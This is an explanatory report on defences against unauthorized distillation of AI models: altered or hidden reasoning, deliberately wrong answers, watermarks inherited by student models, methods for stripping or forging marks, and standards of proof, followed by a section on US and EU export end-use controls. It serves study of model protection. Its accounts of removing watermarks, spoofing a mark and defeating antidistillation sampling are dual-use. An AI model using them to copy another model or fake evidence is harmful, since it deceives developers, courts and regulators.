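Even so, customers pay for accuracy, and few would accept a 20 percent drop so that somebody else's model does worse. The developer might reduce accuracy for a few suspected accounts, but probably not for everyone.

### What the attacker can afford

Libon and colleagues mainly object that claims about such defences rarely specify whom the defence is supposed to stop. They propose describing an attacker by three things, written (*Q*, *D*, *P*).

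*Q* is the query budget, the total number of requests the attacker can make. *D* is the data budget, the number of different prompts the attacker has. Researchers usually treat the two as one number, but good prompts are hard to write, whereas repeating one only requires paying for another answer. An attacker with 1,000 problems and 3,000 requests could ask each problem three times, or concentrate its requests on the problems that most improve the student model.

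*P* is the interface profile, which covers what the attacker can send, what the developer does to the text before returning it, and what comes back. For example, some services let customers write the opening words of the model's response, though Anthropic removed this option starting with Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Others return probabilities along with the text. A defence that works with one interface can fail when the developer adds a feature. What the attacker does on its own computers isn't counted, because the developer can't limit it.

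The original test of antidistillation sampling assumed that an attacker asks each of 5,231 problems once and trains on the unprocessed responses. Libon and colleagues kept the same problems and models and relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Processing the responses before training, which takes no extra requests, raised the student's accuracy well above the original result. When they also doubled the query budget, the protection nearly vanished at the weaker settings of λ. At the 10 cents per exchange assumed earlier, the 5,231 extra requests would cost about $520.

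The developer can raise λ, but then its own customers get more wrong answers. Libon and colleagues weren't looking for the strongest possible attack, so a determined distiller might do better than they did. Their models were also tiny by current standards and the task was school arithmetic, so the experiment doesn't show how the method would perform on a frontier model, and nobody has published a comparable test on one.

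Allouah and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a different approach. According to Libon and colleagues, that work treats distillation as a game between a defender and a student that adapts its training to the defence. Antidistillation defences were much less effective against that student than tests with a passive student had suggested.

The same questions apply to the companies' figures. OpenAI's 0.2 percent covers six attack models against one interface, but its significance also depends on how many attempts each attacker could make at the same piece of reasoning. If each attempt had an independent 0.2 percent chance of success, an attacker with 500 tries would succeed at least once about 63 percent of the time. Anthropic's percentage covers what real distillers achieved in a particular period, with the budgets they had and before they had much time to adjust.

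### Rewriting, paraphrasing and wrong answers

DOGe, a 2025 proposal by Li and colleagues, fine-tunes the teacher itself, rather than changing the sampling formula, so that its normal outputs make poor training data. The developer doesn't need to run a proxy for every token, but DOGe would be harder to apply to suspected accounts alone, because retraining a model takes much longer than changing λ. Libon and colleagues note that DOGe's tests also assumed an attacker that asks each question once and does nothing further to the text.

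*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) describes ways to alter the trace after the teacher has finished it. Some versions use a language model to rewrite the trace, and others use gradients, which are calculations of how each change would affect a student. The simplest version, which instructs a language model to rewrite the trace, strongly reduced how much students learned, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. The rewritten trace can also carry a watermark for proving copying later.

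This looks like a far better trade-off than antidistillation sampling's, but it is hard to reconcile with *DistillGuard*, in which rewriting had almost no effect. Jiang compared nine defences on the same teacher and student, and the most informative results are below. The conversation score is out of 10, and a dash marks a figure left out here.

| Defence | Student's maths | Student's programming | Student's conversation | What an honest customer gets |
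|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 | Normal answers |
| Heaviest paraphrasing | 69.4% | – | – | The same content in other words |
| Wrong answers to 30% of prompts | – | 93.9% | 7.63 | About three deliberately wrong answers in ten |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | Not reduced | – | Answers without the working |

Jiang divided each student's score by the score of the student trained without any defence. Of the 27 results, 26 fell between 0.93 and 1.03, so the defence made almost no difference. The exception was the maths score with the reasoning removed, at 0.46. Limiting answer length also had little effect.

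The two studies probably disagree because they used different kinds of rewriting. Jiang's paraphraser could reorganise the answer but had to keep it correct, so a student could still learn every step. The trace-rewriting researchers set out to make the text less useful for training. A rewritten trace, much like a summary, can stay correct and coherent for a reader while losing much of what a student would learn from it. It is doubtful that the effect would survive later reinforcement learning if Javaheri and colleagues are right about traces that a distiller can approximately reconstruct.

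Inserting deliberate errors is the worst of these defences. With 30 percent of the training answers wrong, the student's maths score fell by at most about 3 percent and its programming score rose. Jiang suggests that the student may have benefited from a smaller set of good examples, though the difference could also be chance. An honest customer would have received the same share of wrong answers. Jiang's attacker was also the simplest possible, training on every answer without checking it. A distiller that checked the answers first would presumably lose even less.

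Javaheri and colleagues think defences that operate on a whole batch of answers may be more promising. One such defence might be the linked sampling that Diao and colleagues proposed, which gives a distiller's many accounts overlapping answers.

### What customers lose

In February Anthropic said it wanted safeguards that make Claude's outputs less useful for distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers." Summaries of the model's reasoning come fairly close to meeting that last condition for someone who only wants an answer, but altered answers do not. Libon and colleagues note that summaries also reduce delays.

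Altering answers only for suspected distillers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI recommend, would still harm honest customers whom a detector flags by mistake. An engineer who gets a subtly wrong calculation is worse off than one who gets an error message. Developers have already altered material without telling customers. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, showed that the service could silently add descriptions of non-existent tools to a session. These fake descriptions are presumably harmless for most users, but they make the service harder to trust.

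Customers can be billed for requests that a safeguard then blocks, so a false alarm can waste their money as well as their time. The rule against changing earlier parts of a conversation also affects ordinary software. A program that shortens old messages to save money, or adds a tool halfway through a job, changes the text that came before the model's reasoning. On Claude, the program may now get an error. On OpenAI's service, the model loses that part of its reasoning and may have to work it out again. Anthropic gives customers instructions, but they still have to rewrite their programs.

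O’Shei objects most to customers losing sight of the model's full reasoning. They pay for the reasoning tokens, and companies that let a model work unattended use them to check what it is doing. He concedes that a reasoning trace isn't always reliable, but says it is often the first sign that a model has stopped following instructions. A company that sees only a summary may not discover the problem until the model has deleted something.

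The developer can still read the full trace, so it could do some of this monitoring itself. But it doesn't know what each customer wanted, and a hospital or bank may have to explain to its regulator why a system acted as it did. Independent researchers lose access too. Interconnects points out that prominent early research on reasoning used Gemini's traces before Google hid them.

A developer could show full traces to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked. This would help the hospital, but any of these customers could leak the traces, and small companies would again have the most trouble qualifying. Customers who need to see every step can already use an open-weight reasoning model, which displays its traces. If they switch to one, the original developer can't enforce any of its use restrictions on the work they do there.

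## Marking outputs and proving that a model was copied

Some of a developer's answers will still reach distillers, whatever it hides or alters. Its own logs can't prove that a particular student model learned from those answers, so the developer can try to make the answers traceable in order to prove it later.

The usual tool is a watermark, a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that the developer can detect with a secret key. Researchers developed watermarks mainly to identify AI-written text, which is still their main use. Anthropic says in *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) that it is marking Claude's text to comply with the EU's AI Act. Proving distillation is harder than identifying text, because the developer has to find the pattern in a second model whose only exposure to it was training on the marked text.

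### The green-list watermark

The best-known design comes from Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. Each token goes through five steps:

1. The model gives every token in its vocabulary a score.
2. The software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to start a random number generator.
3. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list.
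4. The software adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the score of every green token and converts the scores into probabilities.
5. The model picks the next token using those probabilities.

Suppose δ is 2 and a green token and a red one each have a 50 percent probability. The bonus raises the green token's probability to 88 percent. If the red token had started at 99 percent, it would still have a 93 percent probability. For example, after "Barack", the model will nearly always write "Obama", whichever list the word is on. The watermark is therefore strong only where several words would do. Anthropic says that code generally carries less of its watermark for this reason. This is a drawback because many distillers want programming skills.

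To check a text, the developer needs the key but not the model. It works out the green list at each position, counts the green tokens and calculates

$$z = \frac{G - \gamma T}{\sqrt{T\gamma(1-\gamma)}}$$

*G* is the number of green tokens, *T* is the total number of tokens and γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance. *z* is how many standard deviations *G* lies above its expected value. Kirchenbauer and colleagues use a threshold of 4, which unmarked text should exceed about 3 times in 100,000. In one of their examples, with γ at 0.25, 28 of 36 tokens were green, compared with 9 expected by chance, and *z* was above 7.

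A student's preference for green tokens is usually much fainter. Suppose γ is 0.5 and 52 percent of the student's tokens are green. In a sample of 1,000 tokens, *z* is (520 − 500)/√250, or about 1.3. A model that never trained on watermarked text would score at least that high about one time in ten, so the result doesn't prove copying. In 100,000 tokens, *z* is (52,000 − 50,000)/√25,000, or about 12.6, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The score rises because the surplus of green tokens grows in proportion to *T*, while random variation grows only in proportion to √*T*. A tester can therefore detect a very faint preference by collecting enough text. Reaching the threshold of 4 takes 10,000 tokens if 52 percent are green, and 160,000 if 50.5 percent are.

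### What the test assumes

The formula treats each token as an independent coin toss, but a given token always gets the same colour when it follows the same word. A model that writes "Barack Obama" ten times has provided only one observation. If every pair of tokens in the 100,000-token sample appears ten times, the tester has only 10,000 observations, and the correct *z* is 4.0. If the tester ignores the repetition, an innocent model will exceed the threshold about one time in ten, instead of 3 times in 100,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated sequence only once.

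Counting each combination only once may not be enough when the tester is examining a model. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) reports tests on models that had never trained on marked text. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme if the model has learned nothing from marked text, so it should average 0.5 for these models. When the researchers prompted the models with marked text and scored the replies, counting each combination once, the average was below 10⁻³⁰ because the models had repeated pieces of the prompts. When the researchers also excluded every sequence that appeared in a prompt, the average rose to 0.42.

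The developer must also choose its key before looking at the student model, because someone who tried about 30,000 random keys would expect one to produce a score above 4 for a model that was not trained on the developer's outputs.

The *z* formula is an approximation. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) tested it on 500 texts at three thresholds, and it falsely flagged 11.2, 6.8 and 2.4 percent of them, more than the theory predicted each time. More careful tests can avoid these excess false positives. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) checked its test on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages, and the false-positive rate never exceeded the stated one. A tester can also run the test with many unused keys and on unrelated models to see how often it produces a false result.

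### How a student inherits a mark

Sander, Fernandez and colleagues gave the clearest early demonstration that a model can inherit a watermark from the text it is trained on. They had a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter version of the first Llama model on mixtures containing different shares of this text.

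Their results depended on two things: whether the tester could run the student's weights, and whether it knew which answers the distiller had collected.

| Tester's access to the student | Tester has the distiller's answers | Tester doesn't have them |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | p below 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data |
| Answers through an API | p below 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data | p below 10⁻⁵ with about 10% marked data |

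A tester who has the student's weights can feed the teacher's marked text through the student and record which token it would choose at each point. This shows how the student behaves in the contexts where the teacher's preference was present, without waiting for the student to write anything useful. Through an API, the researchers needed about 10,000 queries to get enough text.

The tester also has to guess roughly what the distiller asked about. For students trained on marked English text, the test gave a p-value below 10⁻⁵⁰ in English but only about 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻² in four other languages. Training a student further on text written by people raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸, which weakened the evidence but did not remove it.

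Commercial watermarks may be harder for a student model to learn. Claude's is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024 and uses in Gemini. The software draws several candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and runs a knockout tournament between them, rather than giving green tokens a bonus. In each round, every candidate gets a 0 or a 1 based on the key and the preceding tokens, and a 1 beats a 0. The resulting text contains more tokens that score 1 than chance would produce, but averaged over all possible keys, each token keeps its original probability, so readers should notice no loss of quality.

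Pan, Liu and colleagues compared the two designs in *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025). Their teacher, a 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 model, generated 200,000 questions and answers. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on these, then used it to generate new text from unrelated prompts. The table gives the median p-values for samples of a million tokens.

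| Preceding tokens that set the pattern | Green list | SynthID-Text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10⁻²⁵⁹⁷⁸ | 10⁻⁴⁰²⁷ |
| 1 | 10⁻²⁵³⁶ | 10⁻⁸⁸⁶ |
| 2 | 10⁻²³ | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.64 |

When a watermark's pattern depends on more preceding tokens, the student has far more combinations to learn, and each one appears less often in its training data. With three preceding tokens, neither watermark was detectable in the student.

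TextSeal's results look very different. Sander and colleagues distilled a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model into a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, using reasoning traces for mathematics problems. The watermark pattern depended on three preceding tokens, yet all three watermarks they tried, including SynthID-Text, passed to the student. For TextSeal, their own design, the p-value was about 10⁻¹¹⁰. The watermarks didn't make the traces noticeably worse for training, since every student improved by 10 to 15 percentage points on a school mathematics test.

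The different tests probably explain most of this gap. Pan and colleagues examined new text on unrelated subjects, whereas the TextSeal researchers had the student model's weights and fed the model the exact traces it had trained on. A developer in a real dispute may have the weights, since DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu publish theirs. But it has to work out which of its logged answers the distiller kept, and the distiller may have obtained some of them through resellers. The distiller has probably also mixed them with a lot of other data.

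Watermark evidence that a model was distilled from Claude may not exist yet. Anthropic announced its watermark for future models on 14 August 2026 and has since extended it to many earlier ones, according to its *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. The distillation campaigns Anthropic has described in most detail took place before that announcement, so the answers collected in them probably carry no watermark. Anthropic has also not disclosed how many preceding tokens the watermark uses, saying only that it uses "a few words that come before."

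### Marks made for students

An ordinary watermark passes to a student as a side effect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, instead choose tokens according to what a student is likely to learn from them. Their method starts from the same green list but replaces the fixed bonus with one that varies from token to token. The developer runs a proxy student alongside the teacher, as in antidistillation sampling, and gives each token *t* the score

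$$\Delta(t) = q(t)\,\big(\mathbf{1}[t \text{ is green}] - L\big)$$

*q*(*t*) is the probability that the proxy gives the token, and *L* is the total probability it gives to all green tokens. The term in bold is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one. If *L* is 0.5, a green token with a proxy probability of 40 percent scores 0.2, while one with a probability of 1 percent scores 0.005. This pushes the teacher mainly towards plausible green tokens, which a student would probably learn more easily than odd ones.

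Xu and colleagues tested this with a 7-billion-parameter teacher and 3-billion-parameter students. At the same teacher accuracy on school mathematics, their method gave a p-value of 0.01, compared with 0.09 for an ordinary green list. It also did better on conversation and programming, and when the student came from a different model family than the proxy. But a p-value of 0.01 is weak evidence for a serious accusation, because a company that tested 100 models that were not copies would, on average, wrongly flag one at that threshold.

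Their method of calculating the p-value is deliberately cautious. If a share *g* of *n* separate observations is green, they use

$$p = e^{-2n(g-\gamma)^2}$$

When *g* is 0.52 and γ is 0.5, 10,000 observations give a p-value of about 3 in 10,000, which is ten times the value from the *z* formula. With 100,000 observations, both p-values are negligible.

Stronger marks lower the quality of the teacher's answers, so Xu and colleagues expect a developer to mark only its answers to suspected extraction requests. The developer then depends on the traffic detectors described earlier, and the evidence of copying gets weaker as unmarked answers make up more of the student's training data.

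Reasoning traces are an obvious place for a mark because distillers especially want them. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* reports that marks placed in rewritten traces were detectable in student models with essentially no false alarms. But *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026) found that marking a trace while the model writes it can interfere with the reasoning. When four reasoning models answered medical questions with marking on, they returned to points they had already settled and used less precise terms, although their final diagnoses hardly changed. Marking only the final answers did almost no harm, but a distiller that obtained the traces would have unmarked training data.

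In *ReasMark*, Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put the mark in the length of the reasoning instead of the choice of words. They select trigger words common in prompts on the protected subject, so a distiller will use them unknowingly. They then train the teacher so that these words detectably change the length of its reasoning. A student can inherit this difference, and a tester can measure it through an ordinary API. *ReasMark* reports better results than existing watermarks without harm to the teacher's usefulness. The mark should survive rewording better than a green list, but it might not survive if the distiller receives only summaries of the reasoning, which need not preserve its length.

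### When the distiller processes the data

Pan and colleagues also asked whether a distiller could copy the teacher's abilities without its watermark. Pan did the work as an intern at Zhipu, one of the companies that American developers later accused of distillation. Rewriting the training data without targeting the watermark weakened the marks but left clear traces of the strongest ones. Two methods that did target the watermark raised the detection test's p-values above 0.01 in every setting tested, too high to support an accusation of copying.

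Rewriting the data lowered the Llama student's score on a conversation test by between 15 and 51 percent. The most effective removal method did not rewrite the data, and with it the student's scores usually fell by less than 5 percent or rose. A developer therefore can't assume that removing a mark will ruin the copy. Designing the watermark also involves a trade-off, because a pattern simple enough for a student to learn is easier for an outsider to work out.

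A mark can fade even if the distiller does nothing to remove it. Pan and colleagues trained a student on equal amounts of text from two teachers, one marked with a green list and the other with SynthID-Text. The p-value rose from about 10⁻²⁸ to 10⁻⁸ for the green list and from about 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.003 for SynthID-Text. When two teachers used exactly opposite green lists, the marks cancelled out. Adding more teachers made each mark harder to find without making the student worse. This problem is realistic because the NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese companies of collecting answers from several American developers at once.

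Liu and colleagues' October 2026 benchmark reported more discouraging results on whether students inherit marks, but more encouraging results on removal. They tested three kinds of mark with their Qwen teacher and student, and none appeared consistently in the students. Antidistillation fingerprinting often produced no signal, and the test of Sander, Fernandez and colleagues sometimes gave a marked student a lower score than an unmarked one. Results also varied with the distillation method.

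Rewriting the teacher's answers before training weakened some marks but also made the students less accurate. With lighter rewriting, accuracy was 56 to 57 percent, compared with 56 to 60 percent without rewriting, and the measure of how closely the student imitated the teacher fell by more than half. Heavier rewriting lowered accuracy to between 49 and 51 percent and removed most of the resemblance. A distiller that wants capability and doesn't care about style would lose little by using the lighter form.

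These students trained on only 1,000 answers, compared with 200,000 in Pan and colleagues' experiment and 100,000 in that of Sander, Fernandez and colleagues. A faint pattern may need more data to show up, so the benchmark is poor evidence that marks would fail to appear after a campaign of several million exchanges. It does show that a developer can't conclude from a negative test that a model wasn't copied.

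### Tests that need no watermark

A developer that hasn't watermarked its outputs can compare the suspect model's behaviour with the teacher's. With DuFFin, a method Liu and colleagues included in their benchmark, the developer asks the teacher, the suspect and some unrelated models the same diagnostic questions. If the suspect agrees with the teacher much more than the unrelated models do, it may be a copy. The developer can run this test after the suspected copying, without having altered any of its answers.

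In the benchmark, DuFFin could not reliably distinguish students from unrelated models. It worked for students trained with QEDKS, which writes its own questions, but not for those trained with SeqKD or SODA. Liu and colleagues think DuFFin's questions covered too little of the behaviour that these students had learned. The difficulty is unsurprising given the low fidelity of many students, discussed earlier.

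Another approach, called membership inference, looks for signs that the student was trained on particular texts, for instance by checking whether it assigns them unusually high probability. Xu and colleagues cite several surveys in which most such methods did little better than chance on large language models. They also cite evidence that a model can reproduce a passage it was never trained on, so even a word-for-word match isn't conclusive.

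Sander, Fernandez and colleagues found that membership inference worked very well without a watermark in one situation, giving p-values around 10⁻³⁰ when the tester had the student's weights and knew exactly which answers the distiller had used. This may be Anthropic's best chance of testing models trained on answers from before August 2026, if it kept the answers it sent to the suspect accounts and the distiller published the weights. The evidence would be weaker if the distiller used only a small part of those answers.

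A model giving its name as Claude or ChatGPT is the most eye-catching evidence of copying, but also among the weakest. The web contains many conversations in which a chatbot introduces itself as ChatGPT, and a model trained on those pages can learn to do the same. DeepSeek, for example, has acknowledged that its web data contained answers from OpenAI's models. A distiller can also easily remove the teacher's name from its training data, so this test would tend to catch careless distillers and companies that did not distill at all.

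### How an innocent company could fail the test

A very small p-value rules out chance, but it doesn't show how the marked text reached the student. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues mention two possible sources: web pages, and people who are paid to write training examples but secretly use ChatGPT. Anthropic points out that its mark may appear in a person's own writing after Claude has translated or summarised it. A company could collect such text without opening an Anthropic account.

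A company could also train on the outputs of another company's student model. If the Chinese models that Thinking Machines distilled for Inkling carried a mark from Claude, Inkling might carry a fainter version of it. A positive test would show that some of Inkling's training data descended from Claude's answers, but it would be wrong to conclude that Thinking Machines had broken Anthropic's terms.

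Watermark inheritance also makes forgery possible. A student that has learned a watermark may produce text that appears to come from the teacher, as Xu and colleagues note when they discuss spoofing. An and colleagues developed DITTO, a forgery method based on distillation, in 2026. Someone could use forged text to make a competitor's model look like a copy, or an accused distiller could argue that somebody else had planted the mark.

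The accuser might be dishonest too. In 2024 Jian Liu and colleagues showed that when the accuser supplies the evidence in a test of model ownership, a malicious accuser could choose test inputs that make an independently trained model appear to be stolen. The watermark tests described above raise the same problem of trust, although the study concerned ownership tests in general. An honest developer could reduce the problem by depositing its key and test procedure with a neutral party before the suspect model exists. The neutral party could then choose the prompts and the comparison models.

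Outsiders struggle to check a watermark without the key. In *Watermark Claims Under Test*, Desyatirikov (2026) looked for the watermark that Anthropic says is in Claude Fable 5.1. A published test failed to find it in ten configurations. A redesigned test found a pattern in Fable that was absent from two other Claude models then listed as unmarked. But Fable refused some of the prompts more often than others, which broke the rules Desyatirikov had set in advance, so he recorded the result as inconclusive.

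The same audit found that an unmarked Qwen model had word preferences as strong as the suspicious ones in Fable, so Fable's pattern could have arisen without a watermark. After Anthropic began marking the other two Claude models, one of them developed a pattern like Fable's, which makes a watermark the more likely cause. The audit tested only whether a model was marked. Showing that one company's model had inherited another's mark would require at least as many controls.

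### Who needs how much proof

A company deciding whether to ban a customer needs the least proof. It can act on account records and reverse a mistake. A mark found in a student model is of limited use here because it doesn't reveal which account supplied the text. Anthropic says its watermark carries no information about users. A positive test could justify another look at accounts already under suspicion, but on its own it would be a poor reason to close one.

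A regulator needs a result it can reproduce without relying on the accuser. Anthropic has opened its watermark detector to some regulators, law enforcement bodies and independent researchers in a private preview, but the detector checks texts rather than models. According to Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, an ordinary detector run on a student's output is usually too weak to find an inherited mark. The regulator would need enough answers from the student, and either the key or a trusted laboratory that holds it. If it screens many models, it also needs a much stricter threshold than 0.01. If it can demand training records, those would be better evidence than any statistical test.

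In an American civil case, the developer generally has to show that its whole account is more likely than not to be true, whereas a p-value of 10⁻⁵ concerns only whether chance produced the pattern. The court must also decide whether the defendant obtained the answers, whether it had agreed not to train on them, and whether the marked text could have come from somewhere else. Federal courts also consider whether an expert's method has a known error rate, so results from models not trained on the developer's outputs would matter as much as the result from the suspected copy.

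A separate key for each suspected account would solve much of this problem. If the developer used a key for only one account, finding that key's mark in a student would connect the student to that account's answers. It would be harder to explain the mark by text from the web or other people's use of the model, though the account holder might still have published or sold the answers. The drawback is that the developer could then trace marked text to a customer, which Anthropic currently promises its watermark can't do.

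Public accusations have relied on other evidence, such as the account records behind Anthropic's February case. In February 2026 Xu and colleagues wrote that companies making such claims "lack statistically grounded methods" to support them. In all the tests of copying described here, the researchers trained the student models themselves, so they already knew whether a model had been copied.

Treasury Secretary Bessent came closest to making a claim of this kind in July, when he said the government was finding American watermarks in Chinese models. He might have meant Gemini's watermark, an unannounced one, or something looser, such as a model using another model's name, but he can hardly have meant the watermark that Anthropic announced a month later. To judge the claim, an outsider would need to know which mark the government looked for, how much text it tested and how often the same test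 flagged models with no connection to the teacher.

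## How end-use controls on dual-use goods are run

Governments have tried for decades to control how products are used after they are sold. A dual-use good is one with both civilian and military uses, such as a milling machine that can cut turbine blades for airliners or cruise missiles. Most governments let companies export such goods under end-use controls, which are legal conditions on who may receive a good and what they may do with it. Officials call it diversion when a good reaches a user or use that its licence forbids.

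The United States publishes unusually detailed records of how its controls work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls under the Export Administration Regulations. The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation sets a single control list but leaves licensing and punishment to the member states.

### From the order to the licence

Suppose an American company receives an order for a high-precision milling machine from a firm in Malaysia. The company first classifies the machine by comparing its technical features with the entries on the government's control list. The matching entry and the destination largely determine whether the sale needs a licence. Companies usually classify their own goods. They can ask the Bureau of Industry and Security to do it, but an answer took 201 days on average in fiscal 2023, according to the bureau's *Annual Report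 to Congress Fiscal Year 2023*.

The company then checks everyone involved in the sale against the government's lists. The most important is the Entity List, which names foreign parties that generally can't receive American goods without a licence. It had more than 2,600 entries in 92 countries by late 2023. A listed firm can try to buy through a subsidiary. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of certain listed firms, and Anthropic extended its regional ban to foreign subsidiaries the same month. BIS later paused its rule, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026).

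The buyer then signs an end-user statement saying who will use the machine, where and for what, and promising not to pass it on without permission. Someone planning to divert the machine will sign it too, but the statement gives inspectors an address to visit and gives prosecutors something to charge if it turns out to be false. China's commerce ministry has to issue the statement for many licensed sales to China worth more than $50,000. BIS also keeps an Unverified List of firms whose legitimacy it could not confirm. Those firms must agree in writing to an inspection before they can receive even goods that need no licence.

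EU countries normally require an end-use statement for an individual licence as well. Since March 2024, EU sanctions on Russia have also required exporters of certain sensitive goods to forbid re-export to Russia in their sales contracts with buyers in most other countries. This contract term is much like the pass-on clauses AI developers use, except that a government requires it.

If the machine needs a licence, the company applies to BIS. The licensing officer confirms the parties' names and addresses, the classification, and whether the buyer is allowed to receive the machine. According to the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General (2024), the officer also checks whether the stated use is consistent with how industry generally uses such an item. The Departments of Defense, Energy and State can each recommend approval or denial and propose conditions.

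Agencies don't always agree on those conditions. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, describes seven licences. The Defense Department said BIS had removed conditions from them that the agencies had jointly settled on. BIS acknowledged removing conditions from five, and said the conditions either repeated promises the exporter had already made or didn't apply to the sale. Defense officials learned of the changes only when they looked up old licences as precedents.

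BIS approved 85 percent of the 37,943 applications it processed in fiscal 2023, denied 2 percent and returned the rest without a decision. The low denial rate is weak evidence that the review is lenient, because companies seldom apply when they expect a refusal. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reports that BIS and export lawyers gave this as one reason most applications to supply Chinese firms on the Entity List succeeded.

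Licensing policy also changes with the government. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025* criticises the Biden administration for granting over 2,100 licences to supply firms on the Entity List, and says that BIS granted only 16 new ones in the last three quarters of 2025. A firm's place on the list is therefore a poor guide to what it can buy unless one also knows how officials are deciding applications.

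### Catch-all rules

A control list can't name everything that might be useful in a weapon, so catch-all rules require a licence for an unlisted good when the exporter knows that the buyer intends a forbidden use. If the Malaysian firm had ordered ordinary pumps, the American company would normally need no licence, but it would need one if it knew that the pumps were for a chemical weapons plant.

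American end-use controls cover nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and missiles, and, for certain goods and countries, military use in general. A company's "knowledge" of a covered use includes awareness that it is highly probable, and officials can infer knowledge when the company has deliberately avoided learning the facts. The government can also give a company this knowledge by writing to say that a particular sale needs a licence.

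Under the EU's version, an exporter who knows of a forbidden use must tell the national authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. This rule covers weapons of mass destruction, military uses in countries under an arms embargo, and parts for illegally exported weapons. The 2021 regulation added a catch-all for surveillance technology that a buyer might use for internal repression or serious human rights violations.

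Catch-all rules are the part of export law closest to an AI developer's use restrictions, because they apply based on a product's purpose rather than its technical features. They also have a similar weakness, since they depend on what the seller knows. An exporter that sells microchips to a distributor, which sells them to a trading company, has little chance of learning that they will end up in a drone.

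### Warning signs, visits and penalties

Exporters must watch for warning signs, which American officials call red flags. Typical ones are a buyer that won't say what the product is for, an order that doesn't fit the buyer's business, a customer that turns down installation or training it would normally need, and a freight company named as the final destination. An exporter that sees a red flag has to resolve it before shipping. The Bureau of Industry and Security now sometimes warns exporters itself. In fiscal 2023 it began sending letters that told American companies which of their customers were supplying Russia.

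After delivery, an American official may visit the buyer to carry out an end-use check. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement* (2026) describes the process. A specialist in the United States searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky transactions. The Bureau notifies the foreign government or the company, and an officer arranges the visit through the local embassy. The officer checks on site that the item is there and that the buyer is using it as promised. The visit is then rated favourable, unfavourable (there are signs of diversion or another violation) or unverified (the officer couldn't complete the check, perhaps because nobody could find the company).

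A buyer rated unfavourable or unverified should go on an internal watch list, and an unfavourable rating should also start an investigation. Officials announce many visits in advance, so checks are probably better at finding companies that don't exist or can't show inspectors the goods than at catching a careful buyer who misuses a machine between visits.

Officials can respond to diversion with a warning letter, a seizure, a fine, a ban on further exports or a criminal charge. A civil fine can reach twice the value of the transaction. Whether that deters anyone depends on the chance of getting caught. If a sale earns a profit of 30 percent and the fine is twice the sale price, the expected fine exceeds the profit only if the chance of having to pay it is above 15 percent. Prison terms matter more to an individual, but only in a country whose courts or police will act.

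### The official record

The bureau's annual reports count most of this activity.

| | Fiscal 2023 | Fiscal 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| End-use checks | 1,509 in 62 countries | 1,840 in 73 countries |
| Of these, before shipment | 54 | 54 |
| Warning letters | 515 | 455 |
| Shipments detained | 634 | 705 |
| Seizures | 185 | 232 |
| Criminal convictions | 67 | 65 |
| Prison terms, total | 1,779 months | 2,668 months |
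| Civil penalties | $303.4 million | $108.1 million |

BIS also processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar 2025, in 62 days on average.

A few companies account for much of the penalty totals. The hard-disk maker Seagate paid $300 million of the 2023 total for supplying Huawei, and the design-software company Cadence paid $95 million of the 2025 total. The other 52 civil cases in 2025 averaged about $250,000 each. Many of the convictions have little to do with end-use controls. The 2025 list includes a heroin and fentanyl conspiracy that involved sending drones to Mexico, and false export papers for stolen vehicles.

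The 2025 report doesn't give the number of end-use checks that went badly, but in fiscal 2023, 25 percent led to follow-up such as a licence denial, a listing or an investigation. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* reports that just under a third of the cases closed in fiscal 2025 under the State Department's separate programme for military goods were unfavourable. Officials choose shipments that already look suspicious, so neither figure measures the share of all exports that buyers divert. That share could be much lower, or higher for goods that nobody thought to check. The inspector general concluded in a May audit that BIS can't really tell how much its checks improve compliance.

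As of 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had only 11 export control officers abroad, according to findings in a proposed amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026). The bureau's *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* lists two in Beijing, two in Frankfurt and one each in Hong Kong, Taipei, Singapore, New Delhi, Dubai, Istanbul and Helsinki. They carried out about 88 percent of the checks in fiscal 2025, or roughly 150 each. Embassy staff who promote American exports do some of the rest, and GAO warns that these staff may have to inspect a firearms distributor they had earlier introduced to an American seller.

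The part of BIS that handles licensing had 217 positions in 2013 and 218 in 2024, according to GAO, although applications had grown by 53 percent by 2023. Mondaq's *BIS Seeks Significant Funding Increase for FY 2027* reports that BIS asked Congress for $450 million, up from $235 million, and for 40 more officers abroad.

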